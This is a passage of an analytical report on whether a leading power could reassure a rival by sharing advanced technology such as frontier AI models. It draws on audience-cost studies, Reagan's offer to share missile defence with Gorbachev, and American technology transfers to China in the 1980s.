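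The evidence on voters at home is mixed. In *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* (2015), Levy, McKoy and colleagues asked Americans about a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then intervened, and respondents disapproved of the broken promise. Quek found a similar result in a 2017 experiment on a commitment to peace. But Takei and Paolino did not find the effect when they repeated the study by Levy and colleagues in 2023, which gives some support to Patell and Guest's doubts about American voters.

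Even if voters would punish their leader, the rival has to know it. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, surveyed 1,404 Americans and found that people in a threatened country do recognise that a foreign leader will lose support at home by backing down. But the study was about threats, and backing down from a threat makes a leader look weak. Breaking a promise of restraint may instead gain something voters want, so foreigners may well expect the voters to forgive it.

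### From citizens to officials

Apart from the Israeli studies, all these experiments had American participants. None tested Chinese officials, who would have to judge an American transfer, and there seem to be no comparable experiments on Chinese citizens either. Officials would have months to decide, intelligence reports to read and engineers who could test the model. More information might correct a hasty first impression, but it would also give a sceptic more faults to find.

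The dissertation *Getting Your Message Across* examines how American policymakers judged nine Soviet attempts at reassurance during the Cold War, including offers of strategic arms control. It argues that officials believe a signal when the foreign leaders who send it risk their own political standing and can't pass the loss on to their country if it fails.

If this is right, a president who risked losing office over a transfer might reassure Beijing even if a president seeking hegemony would have taken the same risk. Chinese officials may simply be impressed by a politician's serious personal risk, and a president seeking hegemony who understood this could exploit it.

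### Decisions at home

Sharing AI is dangerous for the leading state partly because the consequences depend on what the recipient does next. Domestic policy decisions usually carry less of this risk. In 2023, Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argued that leaders' choices at home affect their reputations abroad, perhaps as much as their past foreign policy does. Such choices might help when two states trust each other too little to start by making concessions.

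In Kydd's game, a benign player hesitates to cooperate because its partner may cheat. Suppose instead that a government is deciding whether to free its political prisoners. A government that wants a more open society gains 1 by freeing them, and one that wants tight control loses 1, whatever a foreign rival does. The first government will free them even if it is certain the rival is hostile. The second will free them only if the trust it wins abroad is worth more than 1.

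This removes half of the Goldilocks problem. The decision must still be important enough to deter a government that is only pretending, but no decision is too important for a sincere government to make. A government can therefore start with a dramatic reform, whereas arms control between distrustful states has to start small.

A rival can infer something about a government's foreign aims from a domestic reform only if governments' domestic and foreign aims tend to be correlated. If governments seeking hegemony are almost as likely to make the reform as restrained ones, it should hardly change the rival's view.

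The Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev is the leading example of conciliatory moves by a rival. In 1986 the government released the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov from internal exile. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, later wrote that this impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest critics. Exit visas for Soviet Jews rose from about 1,000 in 1986 to 80,000 in 1988, and censorship loosened. Soviet leaders wanted these changes for their own reasons, so they worried little that the West might exploit them, but they feared that cutting their weapons unilaterally would leave them exposed.

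Historians can't easily separate the effect of the reforms from the effect of Soviet concessions abroad in the same years. Kydd treats the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as the first important costly signal from Moscow. But Sakharov's release came a year before the treaty, and American officials were already debating in April 1986 whether the Soviet Union was really changing.

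Even illiberal reforms can reassure a foreign government. When Park Chung-hee seized power in South Korea in 1961, American analysts noted his past communist ties and couldn't rule out that he was a communist agent. Washington initially withheld support from his government. Park cracked down on communists and pushed through economic reforms by authoritarian means, and by October the American ambassador reported that the new regime offered "much hope". President Kennedy received Park at the White House later that year. The crackdown reassured Washington because it suggested that Park would side with the United States in the Cold War.

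A country that leads in AI could likewise restrict how its own government uses the technology. For example, it could require the legislature to approve new kinds of offensive AI weapons, or forbid any single official from controlling the most powerful systems. A restrained government might want such rules to protect its citizens from an abuse of power, while a government that hoped to dominate other states would find them a nuisance. Passing these rules would be much less dangerous than giving a rival a frontier model, and might create enough trust to make a later transfer possible.

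Unlike a transfer, such laws would not narrow the gap in capability. A later government could also repeal them, as the type-shift problem implies. The rival would have to judge which laws were evidence about foreign policy. A law against using AI to spy on Americans might be a great sacrifice for an American government with authoritarian ambitions, but Beijing could learn very little from it about what the same government would do to China.

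## Why did Gorbachev not believe Reagan's offer to share missile defence?

In the 1980s President Ronald Reagan repeatedly offered to share a defence against nuclear missiles with the Soviet Union, though American scientists had only begun to research it. Reagan seems to have meant it, but Mikhail Gorbachev told him in person that he couldn't take the offer seriously. Both governments kept detailed notes of the conversations and later released them, so historians can see what Gorbachev doubted and what American officials said in private.

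### A shield and a first strike

Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics nicknamed Star Wars, on 23 March 1983. At the time, each superpower deterred the other mainly by threatening to retaliate. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, they had agreed to build almost no defences against long-range missiles, because a country that couldn't protect itself from retaliation would be unlikely to start a nuclear war. Reagan thought it uncivilised to rely on a threat to kill millions of people. The US State Department's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985) describes SDI as research into whether advanced defences could replace that threat. Officials hoped to combine several layers of defence to attack missiles soon after launch, in space and on the way down.

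Moscow feared that such a shield would let the United States attack first. American officials understood the logic. According to a document from the period, digitised by the Reagan Library (2025), a side with an effective defence could attack the other "with impunity".

Even an imperfect shield could help an attacker. Suppose the Soviet Union has 10,000 warheads and the American shield stops 90 per cent of incoming warheads. If the Soviets fire everything, 1,000 warheads get through and the United States is destroyed. But if the United States strikes first and destroys 90 per cent of the Soviet warheads on the ground, the Soviets can retaliate with only 1,000, and the shield stops 900 of them. The remaining 100 would still cause a catastrophe, but Soviet planners couldn't be certain that this threat would deter an American president.

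Disarmament would have made this problem worse. If the Soviet Union had first cut its arsenal to 5,000 warheads, only 50 would have got through a defence that stopped 99% of them. Gorbachev wanted deep cuts in nuclear weapons, so he also wanted strict limits on defences while both sides made the cuts.

Gorbachev also worried that weapons built to hit missiles from space might hit targets on the ground, but a Soviet interpreter recalled hearing the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov say that such attacks would be extremely difficult and not worth the expense. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) reports that scientists had also told Gorbachev that extra warheads and decoys could defeat a shield easily and cheaply.

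### The offer at Geneva

Reagan and Gorbachev argued about SDI at their first summit, in Geneva, on 20 November 1985. According to the American record of the session, in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Cold War* (1985), Reagan promised that whoever developed a workable defence would share it. He also offered to open American laboratories so that Soviet scientists could see that nobody was building offensive weapons. Gorbachev would agree to open laboratories only if the two countries first banned weapons in space.

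Gorbachev asked why Reagan wouldn't believe his assurance that the Soviet Union would never attack. Reagan replied that no individual could ask the American people to rely on his personal faith instead of a sound defence. Gorbachev could have given the same answer to Reagan's promise to share missile defence. Instead, he questioned whether Reagan was sincere and pointed out that the United States didn't share its most advanced technology even with its allies.

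The laboratory visits were the more credible half of the offer because they could have begun within months. But visitors would have seen only what the scientists were working on at the time, and, as Gorbachev said, researchers tend to find things they had not expected.

### How Washington planned to share

American officials had started thinking about sharing before Geneva, though not in much technical detail. In October 1985 the CIA and George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, produced a paper on joint control of missile defences. In the accompanying note, quoted in the US State Department's *SDI and Strategic Modernization*, the writers explained that they had considered adding a paragraph on the technology but left it out because it might confuse the reader. Their basic point was that this was "a political proposal".

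In December 1985, Keyworth suggested to Reagan that the two countries jointly control defences in space. The CIA's *Sharing SDI* (1986) shows that in May 1986, six months after Reagan made his offer in Geneva, the agency's director was still choosing someone to join a White House study of "how to go about sharing SDI".

In about July, Reagan's national security adviser, John Poindexter, told him in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)* that officials had rejected Keyworth's idea. They feared that joint control might let the Soviets secretly disable the system or learn how to defeat it. Sharing a defence generally carries the second risk, because a rival who understands the defence well enough to build it also knows more about how to get through it.

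Officials had drawn up criteria for judging other plans. Sharing was supposed to show credibly that the United States did not seek superiority. It was also supposed to be consistent with American policy on technology transfer, protect intelligence sources, leave alliances as strong as before and not undermine America's own defences. A plan that met the last four criteria would have required very little sacrifice, so it could hardly have met the first. Three months before the next summit, the government had a list of possible methods, from sharing research results to sharing whole technologies, but hadn't chosen one.

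### Milk factories

The two leaders met again in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. On the first afternoon, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Reagan offered a treaty that would commit the United States to share "the benefits of strategic defense" as both sides eliminated their ballistic missiles. He argued that without those missiles, neither side could combine a shield with a surprise attack.

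Reagan also appealed to history. When the United States alone had nuclear weapons, he said, "We could have dictated to the whole world, but we didn't." The argument was relevant because it concerned how the country had behaved when it held an enormous advantage. But a different president had made those decisions forty years earlier, and Gorbachev moved on to missiles in Europe.

Near the end of the session, Gorbachev said that the Soviet Union would not build a defence like SDI and had a different solution. Reagan suggested that both countries go ahead with their own, and that the Soviets could give the Americans theirs if it turned out better. Gorbachev replied that he couldn't take the president seriously about sharing, because the United States was unwilling to give the Soviets "oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery, even milk factories". He said that handing over the products of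 high technology would be a "second American Revolution" and would not happen.

Reagan answered that he would give up the project if he thought others would not receive its benefits. Gorbachev said he didn't think the president knew what the project contained. He could accept that Reagan was sincere and still doubt that the American government would do what Reagan said.

Reagan repeated the offer the next morning. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for that session records him describing a "binding Treaty" on sharing research. He said the United States would share out of self-interest, because the technology would not threaten anyone if everyone had it.

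By the afternoon, the leaders were discussing eliminating all nuclear weapons within ten years, but the summit ended without agreement on where the United States could test SDI in the meantime. Gorbachev would accept tests only in laboratories. In the Soviet record, the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), Reagan says that accepting this would hurt him badly at home. Gorbachev answers that if he let the Americans test in space, people in Moscow would call him "a fool and irresponsible leader".

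The talks broke down over testing, and Gorbachev's disbelief about sharing was only part of the reason. But if he had believed the offer, the tests might have seemed less alarming. During the experts' overnight talks, Gorbachev's adviser Georgy Arbatov had told the Americans that their position required "an exceptional level of trust".

### Which explanation does the record support?

Gorbachev gave much the same reason at both summits: the United States did not share even far less important technology. The evidence supported him. *Reagan and Russia* dates the Western embargo on technology for the Soviet bloc to 1950, and notes that Washington banned sales of its most powerful computers to the bloc in 1974. Reagan's administration worried that Moscow was already getting too much Western technology. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reproduces a warning that the Soviets and their allies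 had obtained "vast amounts" of militarily significant technology by legal and illegal means.

Suppose an observer who knows nothing about American trade policy thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Washington would share a working shield. A government that meant to share would have a 90 per cent chance of offering to, and one that didn't would have an 80 per cent chance, since it would lose nothing by offering. The offer should raise the observer's estimate only to 22 per cent. The observer then learns that Washington blocks sales of ordinary machinery. If a government that meant to share had a 50 per cent chance of blocking such sales and one that didn't had a 90 per cent chance, the estimate should fall to about 14 per cent, lower than before the offer.

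Reagan could have replied that it was consistent to refuse the Soviet Union oil equipment but offer to share missile defence, because the equipment would have earned it money to spend on weapons, whereas a shared shield might have made both countries safer. But American officials would then have had to make an exception to their export controls for missile defence, and Poindexter's criteria required the opposite.

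The offer was also hard to believe because the shield didn't exist. A document in the Reagan Library (2025) describes SDI as research that would let a future president and Congress decide, possibly in the early 1990s, whether to develop a defence. According to American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination*, most of the exotic space weapons had moved further from a working design by the end of 1986. Reagan gave up nothing by promising to share them, so a president who wanted superiority could have made the same promise. Reagan could, however, have shared some early research results, which would have given Gorbachev something to examine.

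Reagan's successors would also have had to keep his promise. Under the final American proposal at Reykjavik, either side could deploy defences after 1996, by which time Americans would have voted in three more presidential elections. Reagan told Gorbachev that the leaders at that time might decide SDI was too costly and give it up. They might also have decided to build it and not share it. This is a clear case of the type-shift problem, but Gorbachev never mentioned Reagan's successors in his recorded replies on sharing, where he doubted that the existing American government would share.

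Reagan's promise could have been hard to enforce even though he offered a treaty, which binds a government more than a private assurance does. Each side was already accusing the other of undermining the ABM Treaty. Under Reagan's plan, the Soviet Union would also have destroyed its ballistic missiles before the United States had to share anything, so it would have had less to threaten Washington with if a later president refused.

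The United States might have been able to withhold the technology without even breaking the treaty. The US State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* record that in February 1987 George Shultz reminded his colleagues that they were offering to share "the benefits of SDI, not the technology". He thought abolishing ballistic missiles was itself a way for the whole world to share the benefits. But Reagan had told Gorbachev that everyone would have access to the technology.

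The same minutes suggest that Reagan was sincere. With no Soviets present, he proposed an international missile defence that would protect everyone, and an international group to monitor the work. The minutes also show how isolated he was. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, said the idea of sharing had "always scared the pants off some". When Weinberger asked whether the United States would wait for Soviet agreement, Reagan answered, "Hell no!" Weinberger also said that an earlier American concession, a promise not to deploy defences for seven years, had "entailed no real cost to the SDI program".

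The record best supports Gorbachev's own explanation, which was that he judged the promise by American export policy. Because no shield existed yet, Reagan could not easily prove him wrong. The long delay and the weak enforcement were also good reasons for doubt, but there is less evidence that they influenced him.

Gorbachev also had little use for a shared missile defence. He had said that the Soviet Union would answer SDI by other means, and he told reporters after the summit that SDI's main danger was political, because it would breed distrust (Los Angeles Times, 1986). He wanted the Americans to limit the programme, and would have preferred that neither country build such a defence.

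Savranskaya and Blanton think that if Gorbachev had accepted, Washington would have been under pressure to deliver, probably against fierce opposition from the American military and foreign policy establishment. Accepting would have tested the offer, but it also meant allowing SDI tests outside the laboratory, and Gorbachev would have had to defend that bargain in Moscow. The CIA judged in its 1987 *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* that he would not take the political risk of accepting large cuts in Soviet weapons while SDI remained unconstrained.

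### Missiles and tanks

Gorbachev had more success when he tried to reassure the West. At Reykjavik he had already made concessions on intermediate-range missiles. He stopped insisting that British and French weapons count towards the American total, and accepted a limit of 100 Soviet warheads in Asia. But he offered these only as part of a package that included limits on SDI.

In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped that condition. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which he and Reagan signed that December, abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846, each watched by the other's inspectors.

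Kydd considers the treaty the first important costly signal from Moscow. It was informative because a Soviet government that hoped to intimidate Western Europe would have valued those missiles more than one that didn't. But the signal was limited, because the Soviet Union kept thousands of long-range warheads that could reach the same cities, so even a hostile government might have been willing to give the missiles up.

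Gorbachev went further in a speech at the United Nations on 7 December 1988. He announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years, whatever the West did. It would remove 10,000 tanks from its forces in Europe and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with some units trained to cross rivers under fire.

Kydd counts these cuts among the signals that persuaded many Western observers that the Soviet Union had changed. Tanks and river-crossing units would have led any invasion of Western Europe, so a government that wanted to keep the option of invading would have lost much more by withdrawing them than one that only wanted to defend itself.

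Which forces the Soviet Union cut is better evidence of its intentions than how many troops it cut. The Soviet economy was in trouble and the army was expensive, so even a hostile government might have cut its forces to save money. But it could have done that by disbanding units at home and leaving its tank divisions in Germany.

In January 1989 Brent Scowcroft, the new American national security adviser, still suggested that Gorbachev might be using a peace offensive to divide the Western alliance. Doubts like his faded over the following year, as the Soviet Union let communist governments in Eastern Europe fall without sending in its army.

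### Promising to share and sharing

Gorbachev's concessions removed existing weapons on a timetable of two or three years, and Western governments could watch it happen. Reagan promised technology that hadn't been built yet. His own officials hadn't agreed on what form it would take, and a future president would have to deliver it. The two men may have been equally sincere, but only Gorbachev gave up something that a less sincere leader would have wanted to keep.

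Reagan could have narrowed the gap between his offer and US export policy without waiting for SDI, because Gorbachev had already named goods that the US refused to sell. Approving the sale of oil-drilling equipment would have proved little about missile defence, but it would have removed the example Gorbachev was using against him, and Reagan would have had to overrule his own officials to do it.

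An American president who offered China a frontier AI model today might get a similar answer, because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Chinese officials could reasonably ask why a government that withholds chips would share a model. A promise to share some future model would be even weaker, for the same reasons as Reagan's.

But frontier AI models already exist, unlike the missile defence Reagan offered to share. A government with the developer's cooperation could hand over a model within days, while the president who made the offer was still in office.

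Gorbachev could safely refuse Reagan's offer because his scientists thought they could defeat a missile shield cheaply with decoys. A rival that fears domination through AI may have no comparable countermeasure, and may want the technology for its own sake, so it has more reason to accept an offer it only half believes.

Sharing AI would also be riskier for the leading power than sharing missile defence. Reagan could argue that a shared shield would threaten no one, but a capable AI model can help its owner attack as well as defend.

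A leader in AI could not easily copy what Gorbachev did. Inspectors could count the missiles he destroyed, and the Soviet Union would have needed years and a great deal of money to replace them. If an AI developer deleted a model in front of Chinese inspectors, the inspectors would have no way to know whether the developer had kept a copy.

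## What did American technology transfers to China in the 1980s signal?

American officials wanted a stronger China as a counterweight to Soviet power, so their technology sales to China in the 1980s are not clear proof that a leader can reassure a rival by sharing. China was, like the Soviet Union, a communist state with nuclear weapons, and its soldiers had fought Americans in Korea. Yet Washington had already cleared the sale of torpedoes to China when Gorbachev complained at Reykjavik that the United States wouldn't sell the Soviet Union milk factories. The missile defence that Reagan offered to share with the Soviet Union did not yet exist, while the technology he sold to China did, and some of it was delivered.

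### From embargo to preference

The United States banned all trade with China from the Korean War until 1971. It also coordinated export controls with its allies through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which they founded in 1949 to keep strategic goods from communist countries. For part of that time, CoCom's rules were stricter for China than for the Soviet Union, a gap known as the China differential.

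Computers caused the longest argument. According to *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025), American delegates told CoCom in 1968 that no computer on its control list should go to China, because computers could help improve nuclear warheads and missiles. Japan, Britain and France wanted to sell them. By March 1975, CoCom had ended China's special treatment for 41 of 42 products and kept it only for computers. The next year, President Ford let China buy advanced American computers, although several government agencies objected.

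The United States stopped treating the two communist powers roughly alike after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Nimmo's *United States Policy Regarding Technology Transfer to the People's Republic of China* (1984) describes the result as a new China differential, this time in China's favour. President Carter halted sales of high technology to the Soviet Union. CoCom's members agreed not to propose any exceptions to the controls for Moscow while its army occupied Afghanistan, according to Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*. Meanwhile, Defense Secretary Harold Brown flew to Beijing in January 1980 and approved the sale of a Landsat ground station. It would receive satellite pictures for geologists, but military intelligence officers could obviously use them too. Washington also began to consider Chinese requests for other dual-use goods,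 those with both civilian and military uses.

The Reagan administration went further. On 4 June 1981, the president and his advisers agreed to ease the controls, according to meeting minutes in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *NSC 00012 June 4, 1981 (2)* (1981). One adviser said China would be allowed technology at twice the level the Soviets could buy before they invaded Afghanistan. Later that month, the secretary of state, Alexander Haig, announced in Beijing that the United States would consider selling China arms, case by case.

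Reagan set the limits on transfers in a September directive, the White House's *Munitions/Technology Transfer to the People's Republic of China* (1981). The government would consider selling China weapons for conventional defence, and sometimes helping China to produce them. It would not significantly increase China's ability to attack or send forces abroad. Officials also had to minimise the risks in nuclear weapons and their delivery systems, anti-submarine warfare, electronic warfare and intelligence gathering. For less clearly defensive requests, they would first consider supplying parts and technical help rather than complete weapons.

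In November 1983 the administration moved China into the export-control category that included the NATO countries and friendly non-aligned states. Nimmo expected officials to approve most exports routinely from then on. But almost every licence still needed CoCom's approval, which could take 60 to 90 days or longer. In a memo the CIA has since released, an official called it risky to raise China's hopes before Washington was sure it could satisfy them. In 1985 CoCom agreed to ease controls on some exports to China (The Wall Street Journal, *Cocom agrees to ease some export to China*, 1985).

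### What China received

On 12 June 1984 Reagan allowed China to buy weapons through the Defense Department's foreign military sales programme. The department concentrated on anti-tank weapons, artillery, air defence and equipment for hunting submarines from surface ships. *Structural Dissonance* (Setzekorn, 2018) and a US General Accounting Office audit, *China Military Imports From the United States and the European Union* (1998), detail the main sales.

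| Sale | Agreed | Arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Radar and other electronics for F-8 fighters | Upgrades for 50 aircraft, worth $550 million | Two modified fuselages and four kits |
| Black Hawk helicopters | 24 | 24 |
| Radars for locating enemy artillery | Four | Two before June 1989, two afterwards |
| Mark 46 anti-submarine torpedoes | Four, for testing | Four, after 1992 |
| Factory for large artillery shells | Production equipment | Most of it before June 1989 |

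Setzekorn found that China received less than $90 million worth of American military equipment between 1982 and 1986, although it had signed contracts for hundreds of millions.

President Bush suspended the sales on 5 June 1989, just after the Chinese army had killed demonstrators around Tiananmen Square, and Congress wrote the ban into law in February 1990. In December 1992 Bush let the Defense Department close the four unfinished government programmes, which meant delivering another $36.3 million worth of equipment. The ban covered military goods, so American companies could keep selling China dual-use technology that wasn't on the government's munitions list.

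### A message about Moscow

On the simplest interpretation, the transfers signaled to Beijing and Moscow that Washington had taken China's side. At the June 1981 meeting, Haig argued that American interests required "preserving China against the USSR", because China was tying down 52 Soviet divisions, a quarter of the Soviet army.

Beijing had reason to want reassurance that Washington would not make a deal with Moscow at China's expense. Pollack (1984), in *The Lessons of Coalition Politics*, a RAND Corporation study, notes that fear of such a deal had helped bring the United States and China together in the 1970s. An American government planning one would have been less likely to arm China, since that would anger Moscow.

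Washington might still have offered China arms to put pressure on the Soviets and get better terms from them. Suppose Beijing thought Washington was equally likely to be a loyal partner or to be using China as a bargaining chip. If a loyal partner had a 60 per cent chance of offering arms and one using China as a bargaining chip had a 20 per cent chance, an offer should have raised Beijing's estimate that Washington was loyal from 50 to 75 per cent. The offer would have been useful evidence of loyalty, but not proof.

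Meijer (2015), in *Balancing Conflicting Security Interests*, used newly declassified documents, congressional hearings and interviews to show that American officials had other concerns besides playing the "China card" against Moscow. They didn't want to make China better able to attack the United States or its friends in Asia. They also considered how arms sales to China would affect diplomacy with the Soviets, and whether China would help stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

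The limits on the sales support Meijer's view. The 1981 directive listed anti-submarine warfare among the areas of special risk, presumably because China could use the same equipment against American submarines. If the Soviet threat had been the only consideration, Washington should have been eager to help China hunt Soviet submarines. The administration did later approve the torpedoes, as the Soviet fleet in the Pacific grew. Richard Armitage, a senior Pentagon official at the time, recalled that the department had sold only weapons "that would not threaten any friends".

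Taiwan was the most awkward of those friends. At the same meeting in June 1981, Reagan's advisers discussed selling arms to China and selling aircraft and air-defence missiles to Taiwan. Caspar Weinberger, Brown's successor as defense secretary, didn't want to consult Beijing about Taiwan and said the Chinese "can read about it in the papers". Reagan worried that Beijing might take a badly worded statement as permission to use force. The transfers could show that Washington would help China against the Soviet Union, but not that it would take China's side in every dispute.

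Meijer's finding qualifies the idea that the transfers signalled alignment, but doesn't refute it. The invasion of Afghanistan prompted the change in policy, and Haig defended the policy by citing the number of Soviet divisions. Concern for Taiwan and Japan mainly affected how much technology China could get. Commerce was also a motive. Gong shows that the allies had been relaxing the controls for years to compete for Chinese customers, and one stated aim of the 1983 rules was to help American companies sell more. So some of the technology would probably have reached China even if the Soviet Union had not invaded Afghanistan.

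### How Beijing read the transfers

Chinese leaders were reassured only briefly. In late 1981, a few months after Haig's announcement, they postponed talks on buying American arms. They began calling the United States a "hegemonic power" again, and in October 1982 they opened talks with Moscow. In March 1983 Deng Xiaoping told the speaker of the House of Representatives that relations with the United States had "peaked" in 1979, before most of the transfers had begun.

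Pollack gives several reasons for the change. Chinese leaders thought American policy was inconsistent and doubted that Washington would keep its commitments on Taiwan and on technology transfer. They disagreed with American policies in the developing world and wanted a calmer international situation while they rebuilt their economy. They also thought the Soviet threat was less pressing than it had been in the late 1970s.

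The Chinese had good reason to doubt American technology transfers. On 2 June 1981 a Chinese diplomat complained to the State Department about three cases. General Electric had signed a contract in March 1979 to supply a scanner for a Beijing hospital, but the US government still hadn't approved the export. The United Nations had ordered 12 IBM computers for China's census, and the US government had approved only one of them. Japan wanted to sell China a Hitachi computer, and the diplomat had heard that every CoCom member except the United States had agreed. Two days later, Haig told the president that the Carter administration had made promises to the Chinese and "our bureaucracy would not cooperate".

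The Chinese had much the same reason as Gorbachev to doubt a large American promise, since they were still waiting for a hospital scanner. Admiral Bobby Inman of the CIA said officials had been slow because they feared having to approve the same goods for the Soviets, so the delays may have had little to do with China. But people in Beijing couldn't see that, and Pollack reports that they interpreted the delays as evidence that many American leaders did not take China seriously.

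Quicker deliveries might have made the United States seem more reliable to Beijing but left a deeper worry unresolved. According to Pollack, Chinese leaders feared becoming too dependent on American power, or appearing to be used for America's benefit. Some thought the United States would take advantage of China's weakness. Delivering the computers on time would not have disproved these fears, because a partner that intended to use China against Moscow and then neglect or bully it would have done the same.

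Pollack had to infer much of this from public statements and Chinese behaviour, because Beijing revealed very little of its internal debate. He also finished the study in February 1984, before the largest arms sales. Relations had started to recover by then. The two governments had reached a vague agreement on Taiwan in August 1982, and Weinberger visited Beijing in September 1983. Pollack thinks the Chinese wanted to protect their access to American technology. They may have come to trust the United States a little more, but they could also have wanted its technology without trusting it.

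### Two divided governments

Both governments made the message harder to interpret. Setzekorn describes years of resistance in Washington to the policy that Haig had announced. Haig spoke in Beijing without authority, because Reagan's advisers had planned to tell the Chinese when one of China's generals visited that autumn. His assistant secretary was "absolutely flabbergasted". Haig later complained that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, had used "veto after veto" to slow the transfers. Even supporters of the transfers faced a practical difficulty. Brown had noticed in 1980 that the Chinese mostly wanted to learn how to make things, whereas the Americans preferred to sell them finished products.

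American officials also found it hard to tell who was making decisions in China. In early 1987 China cancelled a US Navy visit to Shanghai. The foreign ministry blamed the Chinese navy's training schedule, a defence ministry official said it was too soon for another visit, and an admiral said China had postponed the visit. The Chinese navy's deputy chief of staff hadn't heard about the cancellation and asked the Americans whether the foreign ministry was responsible.

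A more serious dispute concerned Silkworm anti-ship missiles, which Chinese companies were selling to Iran. Iran could use them against shipping in the Persian Gulf, where the United States was trying to limit the flow of arms. Weinberger wrote to the Chinese defence minister in August 1987 to ask for help, but Setzekorn doubts he was the right person to ask. The arms exporters had no part in the relationship with the Pentagon and were pursuing their own profits, so the American radars going to the Chinese air force gave them little reason to give up a customer.

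So one group could receive American technology while another judged American intentions and a third worried Washington by its conduct. Setzekorn sees this mismatch as a lasting barrier to cooperation. By early 1987 a Pentagon official was reporting that the easy steps had been taken and that talks on critical issues lacked depth. Setzekorn's evidence is mainly American, however, because historians have little access to Chinese records, and Chinese officials may have found the Pentagon just as confusing.

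### "We share an enemy" and "we will not dominate you"

A technology transfer can signal that two countries share an enemy, and it can also signal that the leader will not dominate the recipient. These messages are easy to confuse. The recipient can believe the first if the leader does things that hurt the enemy. But a government can be sincere about the enemy and still intend to dominate its partner once the enemy is gone.

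Sharing with a partner against a common enemy is weak evidence of restraint, as a change to the earlier worked example shows. In that example, the leader shares to avoid preventive action by the recipient. China in the 1980s could do little to stop the United States from becoming stronger, so this version removes that threat. A small transfer lowers the leader's chance of dominating the recipient by 2 percentage points and causes the leader 0.2 of other harm. But it also puts pressure on a common enemy, which is worth 5 to the leader. A restrained leader gains 4.8 by sharing. A hegemony-seeking leader, which values dominance at 100, loses another 2 from the lower chance of dominance but still gains 2.8. Both share, so the recipient learns that the leader fears the enemy but not how the leader would use superiority.

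If the enemy then collapses, the benefit of 5 disappears, and sharing leaves the restrained leader 0.2 worse off and the hegemony-seeking leader 2.2 worse off. Because both would stop sharing, the recipient can't infer from the end of sharing that the leader has become hostile, although it may well feel abandoned.

A common enemy could still give a restrained leader a reason to make a much more revealing gift. Suppose the gift halves the leader's chance of dominance, does 5 of other harm and brings a gain of 20 against the enemy. A restrained leader, which places no value on dominance, would gain 15 overall. A hegemony-seeking leader that values the lost chance at 50 would lose 35, so it would refuse. The gift would therefore be good evidence of restraint, even though the leader also had a selfish reason to make it.

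The American transfers were much smaller than that. Reagan's directive ruled out most of what would have helped China resist American power, such as better means of delivering nuclear weapons. The transfers gave China some protection against Soviet tanks and aircraft, but they gave its leaders little evidence of how the United States would treat them in thirty years. The limits weren't evidence of hostility either, because a restrained government with allies in Tokyo, Seoul and Taipei would have wanted similar ones.

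### When the enemy disappears

The signal of alignment began to weaken while the Soviet Union was still strong. Pollack lists China's declining fear of Moscow among the causes of its move away from Washington in 1981 and 1982, so the value of a shared enemy depends on how dangerous that enemy seems. The signal recovered a little when the Soviets kept adding missiles in Asia and offered Beijing few concessions.

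The end of the arms sales is harder to interpret because Gorbachev visited Beijing and restored normal relations with China in May 1989, only weeks before the killings around Tiananmen Square. Washington gave the killings as its reason for suspending the sales, and they were probably sufficient on their own. But President Bush might have tried harder to save the programmes if he had still needed China to tie down a quarter of the Soviet army.

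By the end of the 1980s, CoCom members were approving many exports to China under preferential rules called the "Green Line". Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office (1992) recorded in a background note that, after the Soviet Union broke up, the United States proposed to end this preference by giving the former Soviet republics better treatment. British officials thought the motive was political rather than strategic, so anger over Tiananmen may have played a part here too. Either way, China lost its claim to special treatment once the Soviet Union was no longer the main target of the controls.

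Trade motivated by profit, which American companies wanted with or without a Soviet threat, proved more durable. GAO found that the State Department approved about $313 million in commercial exports to China from the munitions list between 1990 and April 1998, mostly satellites and related equipment for launch on Chinese rockets.

### Did the transfers arm a future rival?

Some Americans predicted that the United States would regret its generosity. In September 1983 Senator Jake Garn asked how anyone could know that China would not turn American technology against the United States, as he believed the Soviet Union had done. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Assessment of the Risks and Benefits in Technology Transfer to China* (1983) predicted little military effect before the mid-1990s, but warned that many technologies in combination could pose serious threats to the United States and its allies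 in the twenty-first century. The chiefs nevertheless judged that the benefit of having China as a counterweight to Moscow balanced the risk. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Transfer to China* (1987) told Congress that there was "great uncertainty" about whether China would remain a partner.

In 1999 a House committee led by Christopher Cox published a report on how China had obtained American technology. The report's subjects included information on nuclear weapons, missile technology that China gained through satellite exports, and high-performance computers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*. China now has the world's second most powerful armed forces by most measures, so the warnings about a future rival look correct.

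It is much harder to show that the transfers of the 1980s made China powerful. The arms sales were tiny. Between 1990 and 1996 the American government's deliveries made up about 0.7 per cent of the roughly $5.3 billion in military goods that China imported, while almost 90 per cent came from Russia and the Middle East. China did copy an earlier version of the Mark 46 torpedo, and GAO thought the four newer ones could help it improve the copy. But the planned upgrade of 50 fighters produced two fuselages and four kits. The Cox committee dealt largely with espionage and commercial exports, and much of what it described happened after 1989, when China was no longer a partner against Moscow.

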